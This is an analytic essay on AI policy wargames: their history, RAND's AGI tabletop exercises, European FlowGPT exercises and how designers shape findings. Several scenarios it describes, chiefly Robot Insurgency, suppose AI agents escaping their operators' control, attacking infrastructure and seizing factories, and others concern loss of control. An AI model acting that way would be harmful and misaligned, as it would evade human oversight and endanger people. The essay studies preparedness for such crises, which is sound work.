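# Wargames for AI policy: how players, red teams and adjudicators shape what is learned

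## What a policy wargame is and what it can show

A policy wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles, usually as governments or companies, and those decisions affect what happens next. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and try out plans. In the 1950s American scholars and diplomats took up a form with more talk and fewer rules to think through political crises. Since 2017 researchers have applied that form to artificial intelligence. Their games deal with races to build the most capable systems, thefts of those systems, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Many are tabletop exercises, short discussion-based sessions in which players respond to a scenario that often includes events the organisers scripted in advance.

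Some results of a policy wargame come from the players' decisions. Others come from the organisers, who wrote the scenario and ruled on what those decisions led to. A written account can easily mix the two, so anyone who wants to learn from the game has to ask who produced each result.

### One turn of an invented game

Suppose a government office that plans for AI emergencies pays for a one-day game. The office is the sponsor, the body that commissions a game and will use its results. It wants to know how the US government would respond if China stole the weights of an American company's best model. The weights are a file of numbers that lets anyone who has it run the model. Five players form the blue team, the side whose decisions the sponsor wants to study. They play the national security adviser, two cabinet secretaries, the company's chief executive and its head of security. Three specialists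 on Chinese politics form the red team, which represents the opponent and tries to defeat blue's plans. The organisers, called the white cell or control, work from a third room. They supply information, run the clock and decide outcomes. One of them, the facilitator, sits with the blue team and keeps the discussion moving.

In each turn, the players receive a situation, decide what to do, and learn what follows. Turn one opens with a page dated March 2028, in which the company has found that someone copied the weights nine days earlier. Blue has forty minutes to decide. Halfway through, the white cell hands over an inject, a piece of new information. In this case, a newspaper will print the story tonight. Blue argues and then writes orders for the company to halt training of its next model and for the adviser to send Beijing a private warning. Red, which has not seen these orders, denies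 the theft and moves the stolen model to a military laboratory.

The next step is adjudication, which means deciding what results from the moves. The adjudicator can be a person, a panel, a set of rules or a program. In this game, a panel of two from the white cell rules that the halt holds, that word of it leaks, and that two allied governments believe Beijing's denial. Those rulings become the briefing for turn two. After three turns, everyone meets for the debrief, a structured discussion of what the players decided, why, and what follows from it. Some weeks later, the organisers publish an after-action report, which gives their account of the game and their conclusions.

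A wargame's report might warn that halting AI training after a theft makes allies lose confidence in America. In this example, two people on a panel, not the players, decided that this would happen, in perhaps ten minutes. The halt can more reasonably be called a finding because five players chose it. But they did so under a time limit and a newspaper deadline that the organisers had set, and they might have chosen differently with a week to think.

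### What sets a wargame apart

Peter Perla, who wrote the standard book on wargaming, *The Art of Wargaming*, complained that defence analysts use the word "wargame" for almost any model of war, including computer simulations without players. His own definition requires that no actual forces operate, and that the flow of events affects, and is affected by, the decisions of players on opposing sides. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adopted this definition as good as any. The American joint doctrine that Appleget, Kline and Burks quote is a little wider. It requires conflict or competition in an artificial setting, where people make decisions and respond to the consequences.

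These definitions exclude scenario workshops and computer simulations, though either could be used to study the stolen model. A scenario workshop on the theft would produce several written futures. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, describes a method from the futurist Edward Cornish that produces five, including a surprise-free future, a disaster and a transformation. The group would base all five on the same variables, then work out the conditions for each and how likely it is. Participants would not face an opponent or have to deal with the consequences of their earlier choices. A computer simulation could run the theft thousands of times under fixed rules, but it would include human choices only as assumptions in the code.

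A game-theory model, sometimes confused with a wargame because of the shared word "game", gives each side a set of options, assigns a payoff to every combination, and works out each side's best choice given what the other does. The logic is exact, but real officials might not notice those options or value them that way. In War on the Rocks, Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at the American research organisation RAND, described a team there that had built a game-theory model of conflict in space to find the conditions that support deterrence. Before paying for a program that could examine thousands of cases, the team wanted to check the model against how people behave.

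Some events called wargames are closer to planning meetings or expert panels. Yuna Huh Wong, in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), asks whether at least two opposing sides have an equal chance to affect the outcome, and how much of the time participants speak in role rather than comment as experts. Wong recalls a State Department official who grew red-faced with anger at the United States while playing a foreign host government. On Wong's account, an AI exercise in which one government responds to a scripted accident looks more like planning, and a discussion among specialists of what China might do is an expert panel. Wong doesn't object to either, but an organiser who presents a panel's opinions as the result of a wargame is claiming evidence from an interaction that didn't take place.

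### From Prussia and RAND to AI

Military wargaming goes back to Prussia, where an official named Reisswitz built a tabletop battlefield with an umpire in 1811 (Caffrey, 2000). In *Political Gaming*, Lincoln Bloomfield (1959), a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how political games differ from war games. Material factors usually decide the outcome of a war game, he wrote, and the organisers can name a victor by counting territory and casualties. In a political game human factors matter most, and victory is "not a very meaningful concept". He knew of earlier games that combined the two. In the 1930s the German army's academy brought officers, politicians and businessmen together for yearly games, including one about how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

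The American political game took shape at RAND in the mid-1950s, when two RAND divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study based on RAND's archives, compares them. In the mathematicians' version, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. They could trade, form alliances, subvert governments and go to war, and the rules fixed the consequences. For example, if a country that had not yet been hit that year attacked with hydrogen bombs, and its target had not been attacked the year before, the target lost 50% of its capital and 30% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to be used in building the model but not during play. He likened the player to an analogue computer that takes in stimuli and puts out strategic decisions. In one play, the United States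 and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both.

RAND's social scientists found this absurdly unrealistic. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, with two colleagues, designed their own version and ran it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Area specialists played the governments and could try anything the referees found plausible for their country. They submitted moves in secret, and the referees could leak all or part of a move to the other side, or a distorted version of it. A committee called "Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of leaders. The foreign teams had to act as they thought their governments would, while the American team could follow whatever strategy it judged best. Three senior foreign service officers joined the RAND staff for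 the fourth run, and the participants spent nearly all their time on it for a month.

Nobody in the social scientists' game used a nuclear weapon. Players who had argued in print for bold policies turned cautious once they had to carry them out, and W. P. Davison later wrote of a "sense of crushing responsibility". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to the game's realism, which engaged the players' emotions. That may be right, but the two games also differed in who played, whether moves were secret, and whether the rules turned a nuclear attack into a known percentage loss. According to the study, nobody can be certain why the mathematicians' players launched so readily. Still, two teams at one institution gamed the same conflict in the same few years and got opposite results on the most important question, whether players would use nuclear weapons. The design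 of the games strongly influenced at least one of those results.

The social scientists' version spread, and Bloomfield adopted it at MIT. The political scientist Reid Pauly later examined 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. The economist Thomas Schelling took part in similar crisis games for the US government in the early 1960s, with red, blue and control teams. He expected them to escalate easily, but in recollections published by the broadcaster WGBH, he describes a control team that fed both sides misinformation to provoke them and rarely succeeded. He thought senior officials could not bring themselves to be reckless even in play, and that they assumed the Soviets were just as cautious. He also noted that the people playing the Soviets came from the American government, with an occasional NATO ally. That makes his first explanation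 less reassuring, because the restraint on both sides came from much the same kind of person.

RAND staff disagreed about the value of such games. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones debated the question in internal drafts in 1964, and Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still current.

AI entered this tradition in July 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out a first AI strategy role-play that month. It had no fixed structure, which makes it much closer to Goldhamer and Speier's approach than to Helmer's. Over the next two years it grew into the tabletop game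 Intelligence Rising.

### What people run them for

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, claimed that their game educated its players, tested strategies in advance of real events, and identified problems for further research. Bartels has since offered a finer division, summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, into four kinds of game that can inform policy. Each suits a different question about AI.

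A *system exploration* game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. One about AI might explore who in a government could actually stop a company's training run, and how long it would take them to find out that they needed to. An *alternative conditions* game tests how a change in the players' circumstances changes their decisions, such as whether a cabinet acts differently when it hears of a dangerous capability from the developer rather than from a journalist. This requires at least two plays that differ only in the source of the news. An *innovation* game is used to find options outside the status quo, such as something that two rival states could offer each other to slow a race when neither trusts the other's word. An *evaluation* game tests players' actions against a standard set beforehand. A company might use one to see whether its staff, following the emergency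 plan, can shut down a misbehaving system within the hour the plan allows.

Teaching is a fifth use, and the one with the longest record of satisfied users. Bloomfield reported wide agreement that the clearest successes of political gaming were educational, and Bartels calls the benefits for military education well documented. Perla and McGrady, in *Why Wargaming Works*, go further, arguing that a successful game turns its participants into decision makers better able to face real challenges. A record of the play cannot settle that claim, because it concerns what players do afterwards.

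Using a wargame to teach conflicts with using it to learn about the world. A teacher picks a scenario because it brings out a lesson, so seeing that lesson in game after game is weak evidence about the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game that is still useful for exploring plausible futures, and readers of its results have to keep both purposes in mind.

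### What kind of knowledge comes out

Schelling gave the best-known argument for gaming in a 1987 essay, *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, which the economics blog *Conversable Economist* (2020) quotes at length. He argues that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent with other ideas supplies some of those things. Schelling also says that games motivate people, help them memorise a map, and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose in earnest, but that these benefits do not in principle rule out reaching the same insights through ordinary analysis.

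In one of the games he recalled for WGBH, American, British, French and German officials tested an agreement under which a crisis would pass through three stages, each with its decisions fixed in advance. After two and a half days, the players agreed that the procedure had mainly changed what they argued about. Instead of disputing what to do next, they were using the same arguments to dispute which stage they were in. A careful reader of the agreement could have foreseen this, but apparently none of its drafters had.

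Schelling's point about the limits of a single mind seems hard to dispute, but it is less clear that only a game can overcome them. Bloomfield granted that a conference table also brings several minds together, but said a game's special value lies in exposing players to the "antagonistic will" of someone who starts from very different assumptions. If the red team shares blue's assumptions, much of that value is lost. The white cell must also accept a surprising move, and its members have blind spots of their own. In a 1958 game, some MIT students anticipated that French settlers and soldiers in Algeria would rebel. The umpires doubted that the move was plausible, but the rebellion came soon afterwards.

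Perla bases the case for gaming on players' decisions. If those decisions are what make an exercise a wargame, then researchers should study them and the reasons behind them. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, similarly holds that their main value lies in understanding the behaviour that led to an outcome, and that the outcome matters less. In the invented game, the useful record would be the blue team's forty minutes of argument about the halt.

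These two defences need different amounts of evidence. A single play is enough to identify a new possibility, but a claim about how officials tend to choose needs many more because, as Wong points out, the same players in the same game may produce a different result on another day, for reasons that are hard to trace. Wong holds that a game cannot prove a theory, though a believable sequence of play that conflicts with the theory can count as evidence against it. How believable the sequence is depends on the adjudication and the quality of the players.

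Neither defence makes a game a forecast. A game can show that something could happen without showing how likely it is, and a record of why five people halted a training run describes only how those five responded to consequences that a panel invented. Bloomfield called prediction by gaming "the ultimate temerity", although he knew that RAND's 1956 game had anticipated several real events, including a small Soviet troop withdrawal from Germany and a split in NATO over the use of force against Egypt. Without a count of the misses, a few striking hits cannot show that a method predicts. Publishing a game's findings can also change what happens, which makes its accuracy harder to judge. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban give the example of American defence games that reportedly found that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably succeed. If governments respond by strengthening Taiwan and an invasion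 then fails, the failure does not show that the games were badly run.

Wargames cannot answer some questions about AI. Players can decide how to respond to news that a model has escaped its operators' control, but finding out whether a model could escape requires technical tests. Bartels makes the same point about weapons in War on the Rocks, writing that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform and that games work best alongside modelling and exercises. Perla called that combination the "cycle of research". A later War on the Rocks article explains that wargames, exercises and analysis inform one another, together with history and real operations, so that people can use other methods to test a possibility first raised in a game.

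## Choosing the question and the format

No single exercise would answer every question a sponsor might have about the stolen model in the invented game. To learn what a cabinet would want to know on the first morning, the organisers can give one team a written crisis and take notes. To learn how Beijing might answer a private warning, they need players who represent Beijing and are free to choose its response. Only the company's own engineers can find out whether it could halt its training run within an hour, and they would have to try it. An organiser who chooses a format first, because it is cheap or familiar, rules out some of these answers.

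RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, are a good case for studying this trade-off. Since 2025 RAND has run many groups through the same short format with different crises, and its reports describe the design in enough detail for readers to trace many of the findings to it.

### The Day After method

The format is older than the concern with AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes "The Day After...", a type of exercise that RAND had used to study the spread of nuclear weapons and adapted in 1995 to attacks on computer networks. Participants worked through a scenario set around 2000, in which Iran was in conflict with the United States and its allies over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995 and revised it as its ideas about information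 warfare developed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version step by step. The game lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests and duties of an office without imitating anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND tells players to assume that the world is otherwise much like today's, with similar politics and similar weak points in its computer systems.

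In turn 1 a subject expert briefs the committee from intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and the likely consequences of each option. The players' imaginary staffs have prepared some of the options in advance. The committee works towards a recommendation for the president. In turn 2 the expert presents later news, usually worse, and the committee discusses it in the same way. At the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendations. In some sessions the players also work backwards from the crisis to identify steps that could have prevented or softened it.

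Throughout, a notetaker listens for the issues that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks, or plans prepared in advance, that they wished they had. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs and add needs that no player stated but that the discussion seemed to imply.

Smith and colleagues defend this design by arguing that AGI policy will probably develop through crises. They doubt Washington will rely mainly on rules adopted beforehand, because AGI's effects could be very large and are hard to foresee in detail. They therefore want to find out now what officials would lack in a crisis. They also wanted a wide range of participants, since nobody knows whose experience will turn out to matter, and a two-hour session with no reading can be repeated for many different groups.

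That is a reasonable match between question and format, but the drawback is that RAND writes turn 2 before the players sit down, so they get the same news whatever the committee recommended in turn 1. The Day After format is therefore a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame in the strict sense. Smith and colleagues mostly call it an exercise, while RAND's later reports tend to use "game".

One advantage of having no adjudication is that no panel can slip in a result of its own, as one did in the invented game. The designers still influence the results through the script and the three headings under which the notetaker writes. Players can request capabilities without spending anything or giving up one to get another, so they have little reason to keep the list short. Smith and colleagues drew seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks from four runs of Robot Insurgency.

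### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 players, including officials and analysts. In turn 1, the committee meets after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. The government cannot tell who is responsible. It is considering both military options against the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, which are programs that can act on their own.

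Turn 2 takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started to take over factories. They do not communicate with the government, and nobody knows their goals.

The main finding was that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, players might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China and seek its close help in the same week. Some players in every run therefore called for investment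 in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly.

The designers' choices strongly influenced this finding. They did not tell players who the attacker was, and the first decision they set for turn 1 was how to respond without knowing for certain. Any group given that question will discuss attribution, so it means very little that all four did.

The players added the judgement that the best response to one suspect rules out the best response to another. They could have concluded instead that the first two days would look much the same whoever was to blame, and they partly did, since they also listed measures worth taking in any case: strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Knowing which measures can start at once and which must wait until the culprit is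 identified is more useful to a planner than knowing only that attribution matters.

The recommendation to invest in attribution has weaker support. The exercise would need to show that identifying the culprit earlier leads to a better outcome, but a Day After exercise doesn't produce outcomes. In turn 2 the players learned for certain who was responsible, without using any resources to find out. Many still found current capabilities inadequate and thought that an effective response to agents that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible. If they had known the culprit a week earlier, they might have saved the situation, but the runs provide no evidence either way.

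A better test would compare groups that learn in turn 1 who was responsible for the attack with groups that do not, which Bartels would call an alternative conditions game. Smith and colleagues say RAND's future runs may do something similar, either by giving players the means to analyse and attribute the attack quickly or by assuming the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Those runs could show whether the additions change what a committee recommends, but not whether anyone can build such tools, because the designers would give them to the players.

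The players' pessimism about American defences also had mixed origins. RAND told them to assume that vulnerabilities would be comparable to today's, then presented an attacker far more capable than those defences were built to handle. If AI agents could seize factories, AI systems might well be defending company and government networks too. Some players in every run asked for plans to develop such defences rapidly, which suggests that they had noticed their absence.

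RAND made only small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so differences between the runs are easier to attribute to the players. Two groups discussed the public's reaction, and their members disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be infected, which could remove a threat or wreck equipment the country needed. Only one group pointed out that agents this capable would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks too, although all four had recommended responses in turn 2 that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. A tally of themes across the four runs would rank the point about telecommunications near the bottom, but it may be the most valuable one anyone made, and it is the kind of discovery Schelling had in mind when he defended gaming.

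### The same format with other crises

RAND has since reported on several other scenarios, and the main topics of each discussion closely matched the script. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis without an attack. In turn 1, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company claims to have crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players worried about whether the technical claims were true, which the designers had again left open.

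Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI transforms biological threats or merely adds to them, and whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which is a natural choice for players responding to an outbreak. A group that began with a company's request to release a biology model might have given the highest priority to controls on the model. All ten groups began from the same pandemic, so the exercises don't show how a different starting point would change the players' priorities.

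The players did contribute their own reasons for favouring different policies, which RAND had not written and which even a single run can reveal. In Two Moonshots, they disagreed about what it would mean for China to reach AGI first. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Others worried most about the danger from AI itself and would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues connect each recommendation to the judgement behind it, so readers who disagree can see which belief they dispute.

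Attribution came up again in two other scenarios. One was Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that a Chinese system called LING MAO finds and repairs software flaws so quickly that long-standing American access to Chinese networks is disappearing. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American industry, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't settle whether China's government, an AI system that has escaped its operators, or a third party is responsible.

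In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), which covers seven games, the designers had decided that China was the culprit. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety through an influence campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players still struggled to work out who was responsible quickly enough to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. This gives the attribution finding some support from a different script, but the support is limited because designers who know the culprit can still write a scenario that makes the culprit hard to identify.

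Cyber Surprise also produced the most alarming behaviour in the series. Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Part of that urgency came from the designers, who wrote the loss of access into the scenario. The format may also have contributed, because a committee that recommends sabotage in a Day After exercise never faces retaliation. Goldhamer and Speier's players, who faced live opponents, grew cautious. The two sets of games differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the scenario should be played against live opponents before anyone cites Cyber Surprise as evidence that American officials would escalate.

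### FlowGPT

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that applied the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government has publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, a competitor appears with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The cabinet then loses most of the influence it had when the only developer involved was one it had funded.

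The officials knew that criminals were behind the attacks, and Shamir and colleagues do not list attribution among the main issues. They do list the awkwardness of acting against a national champion, because the designers had given the cabinet one. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks for themselves, and one of the resulting priorities is independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. This may be good advice, but the exercise is hardly evidence for it. Shamir and colleagues also report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, although all the participants played members of the same cabinet.

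Another finding describes what the officials did. They had no agreed trigger for treating an AI incident as a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. Shamir and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance. This may not help, because in the allied crisis game that Schelling recalled, stages fixed in advance only gave the players something else to dispute. RAND could test whether AI thresholds work any better by giving the next cabinet the same crisis and a set of thresholds.

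### Counting the games

The number of games behind RAND's findings is harder to establish than the individual reports suggest. In autumn 2025, RAND's Rich Girven wrote that the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 players a session. The web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now refers to hundreds of simulations.

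Three syntheses from 2026 combine scenarios. RAND's synthesis on loss of control draws on 26 games in five scenarios: Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Remote Control, and one about energy on the Korean Peninsula. It leaves out Robot Insurgency, the most obvious candidate. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, from Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. In nearly all of those games, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. The third synthesis covers 17 games that RAND held or set in Europe.

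| Report | Games | When played | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | None apparent |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 | None apparent |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | Loss-of-control synthesis |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | By April 2026 | None apparent |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | None apparent |
| Loss-of-control synthesis | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Cyber Surprise, economic and European reports |
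| Economic synthesis | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Loss-of-control synthesis, through Business and Civil Society |
| European synthesis | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Loss-of-control synthesis, through European Energy |

The column adds up to 102 games, but the number of separate games is probably lower. The two syntheses with 26 games each share a scenario and nine months of play, and RAND introduces both with the same phrase about a time when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". If both include the same Business and Civil Society sessions, a recommendation that appears in both is supported by fewer than 52 games. The column leaves out the three FlowGPT sessions, which would bring the total to 105.

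Combining scenarios is still useful, because a request that recurs under different scripts is less likely to come from any one of them. The best candidate for such a request is the government's ability to judge AI systems for itself. Players wanted it when a rogue agent attacked, when a company claimed to have AGI and when criminals exploited FlowGPT. The economic synthesis also recommends it, in place of reliance on what AI companies report about their own systems. Although no single script can explain this pattern, the shared format might, because every session presented a committee with an AI system it did not understand, gave it two hours, and recorded what it said it lacked. A useful check would be a scenario in which the government had good technical information from the start and still could not decide.

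Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", which fits the format. He also writes that the sessions reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but it is difficult to see how they could, because nobody can tell which committee decided well without consequences or a standard set beforehand.

### When another state can answer

In all of the Day After exercises described so far, other governments are part of the script and no one plays them. Players in Two Moonshots wanted to outpace China or bargain with it, but China appeared only in an intelligence report. Every group in Robot Insurgency thought a back channel to Beijing would help, but no one played the Chinese government, so no one could refuse to use it.

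RAND built a separate game, Tsunami, to explore relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes it as a way to examine how national leaders make decisions while developing AGI and introducing it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. The lessons concern both how to design such a game and how nations might behave towards one another, a subject on which a single committee can offer only opinions.

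Suppose RAND replayed Cyber Surprise with three people playing the Chinese leadership. If the American players tried to sabotage LING MAO, the Chinese players might retaliate, fail to notice, or embarrass Washington by publicly offering talks, and the American players would have to deal with the result in the next turn. The organisers could learn whether the American players still favour sabotage once China can respond. But someone would have to rule on whether the sabotage worked, a problem that the Day After format avoids. That ruling could shape the result as much as the missing culprit shaped Robot Insurgency. Intelligence Rising, whose players also compete, depends on such rulings too.

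Interaction also takes time. Few serving officials will give up the days or weeks that the older political games took, so an organiser who includes an opponent will usually have fewer runs to learn from.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of game-theory models, without human players, to study the race between states. It eventually adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals, which could create conditions for cooperation. A much simpler model than Root's shows why. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. A state that races gains an advantage worth *g* at its rival's expense, but it also creates a risk that lowers both states' payoffs by *r*. If both race, the advantages cancel and each state loses 2*r*. Each will still race if *g* is larger than *r*, because racing leaves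 it better off by *g* − *r* whatever the other does. If *r* is larger, each does better to hold back.

The result of this small model depends on which of the two numbers is larger, and the modeller has to assume the answer. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about nearly the same question when they weighed the advantage of getting to AGI first against the danger of AGI itself. A modeller can learn from the exercise that informed people hold both views, and the players can use the model to see how much their recommendation depends on which view they hold. Studying whether Beijing would recognise a good reason to cooperate, or trust an American offer, calls for a game in which someone plays Beijing.

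The table matches some common questions about AI crises with formats. The times for the interactive games come from the older examples, because those have known lengths.

| Question | Suitable format | Cost | Findings it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would officials want to know and have ready in a crisis? | One team and a scripted crisis, as in Robot Insurgency or FlowGPT | Two hours for a standard Day After session, with 10 to 16 players, a facilitator, an expert and a notetaker | What any decision would lead to; how an opponent would respond; which capability is worth its price |
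| Would faster attribution, or a set of agreed thresholds, change what officials decide? | The same scripted exercise in two versions that differ in one respect | At least twice as many sessions, with similar players in each version | Whether the tool can be built; whether the changed decision would turn out better |
| How might another state respond to a move, and what would follow? | Two or more teams whose moves affect one another, with an adjudicator | From two and a half days to a month in the older games, plus people who know each country well | How likely that response is; effects that do not depend on the adjudicator's rulings |
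| What is each side's best choice, given its options and what it values? | A game-theory model | An analyst's time and no players | Options that the modeller left out; what real officials value or would notice |
| Can staff shut down a misbehaving system within the hour that the plan allows? | A drill with the real staff and a safe copy of the system | Engineers' time and access to the company's systems | Whether leaders would give the order; how rivals or the public would react |

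## Choosing players and mixing expertise

Organisers have to find someone able to play each role, such as the Chinese government. It is more useful to choose players for knowledge that the others could not learn from a briefing page than for rank or enthusiasm. Rank and enthusiasm are the easiest grounds for choosing, but they are poor guides to what a person would add.

### What each kind of player adds

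Players get part of what they need from the role itself. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which participants read the same papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Half had learned beforehand that they would act for the complainant and half for the defendant, and each group interpreted the papers in its own side's favour. A civil servant who plays a chief executive will probably pick up some of a chief executive's partiality in the same way, but will not learn from the role how long it takes to halt a training run.

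AI researchers know what current systems can do and roughly what would have to change before a scenario could happen. Without them, a group can easily treat a rogue AI system as a human enemy with unusual weapons. Players in Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise about AI agents that attack infrastructure, wanted to understand the agents' motivations and psychology. They also considered counterattacks ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A group needs someone who can judge whether isolating one data centre would help once the agents have spread around the world.

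Officials know who can sign an order, which lawyers have to see it first and how long that takes. A group without officials may recommend things that nobody has the power to do, or overlook powers that already exist. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to protect critical infrastructure by cutting it off, but the players did not know which parts were most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of sectors. Someone who had planned for emergencies in one of those sectors could probably have been more specific.

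Regional specialists know how another state reaches decisions. Without them, players tend to assume that foreign leaders will see the crisis as they do. The Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, which would depend on who there could answer and what they would suspect. RAND chose its analysts for their familiarity with AI, AI policy and national security, and its report has no separate category for China specialists.

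Company staff know what their firms stand to gain and lose. Without them, a group can start treating companies as if they were part of the government. The Robot Insurgency players planned to shut down robots in partnership with the companies that make and sell them, and many noted that the government might need help from AI laboratories because most of the talent works there. RAND mentions no company staff among the players, so there may have been no one to explain what a company would want in return.

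Outsiders, from fields with no stake in AI policy, are useful because they do not share the other players' assumptions, some of which are wrong in a consistent direction. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys, from 2004 to 2024, of 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the American public. The professionals consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. Two Robot Insurgency groups discussed how the public might react to the attack, which professionals may also misjudge. A mayor or a hospital manager could be wrong about it too, but could at least challenge the officials' view.

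### Who played Robot Insurgency

RAND published a breakdown of its players, which many organisers would not do. The players included former deputy secretaries.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
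| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The four groups differed widely in government experience. Everyone in run 4 had worked in government, but only one person in run 3 had, and junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats on that run's imaginary cabinet committee. Analysts made up two-thirds of the players overall. Smith and colleagues write that two groups included principals in roles they knew at first hand and that two mixed former principals with analysts, but neither description fits run 3.

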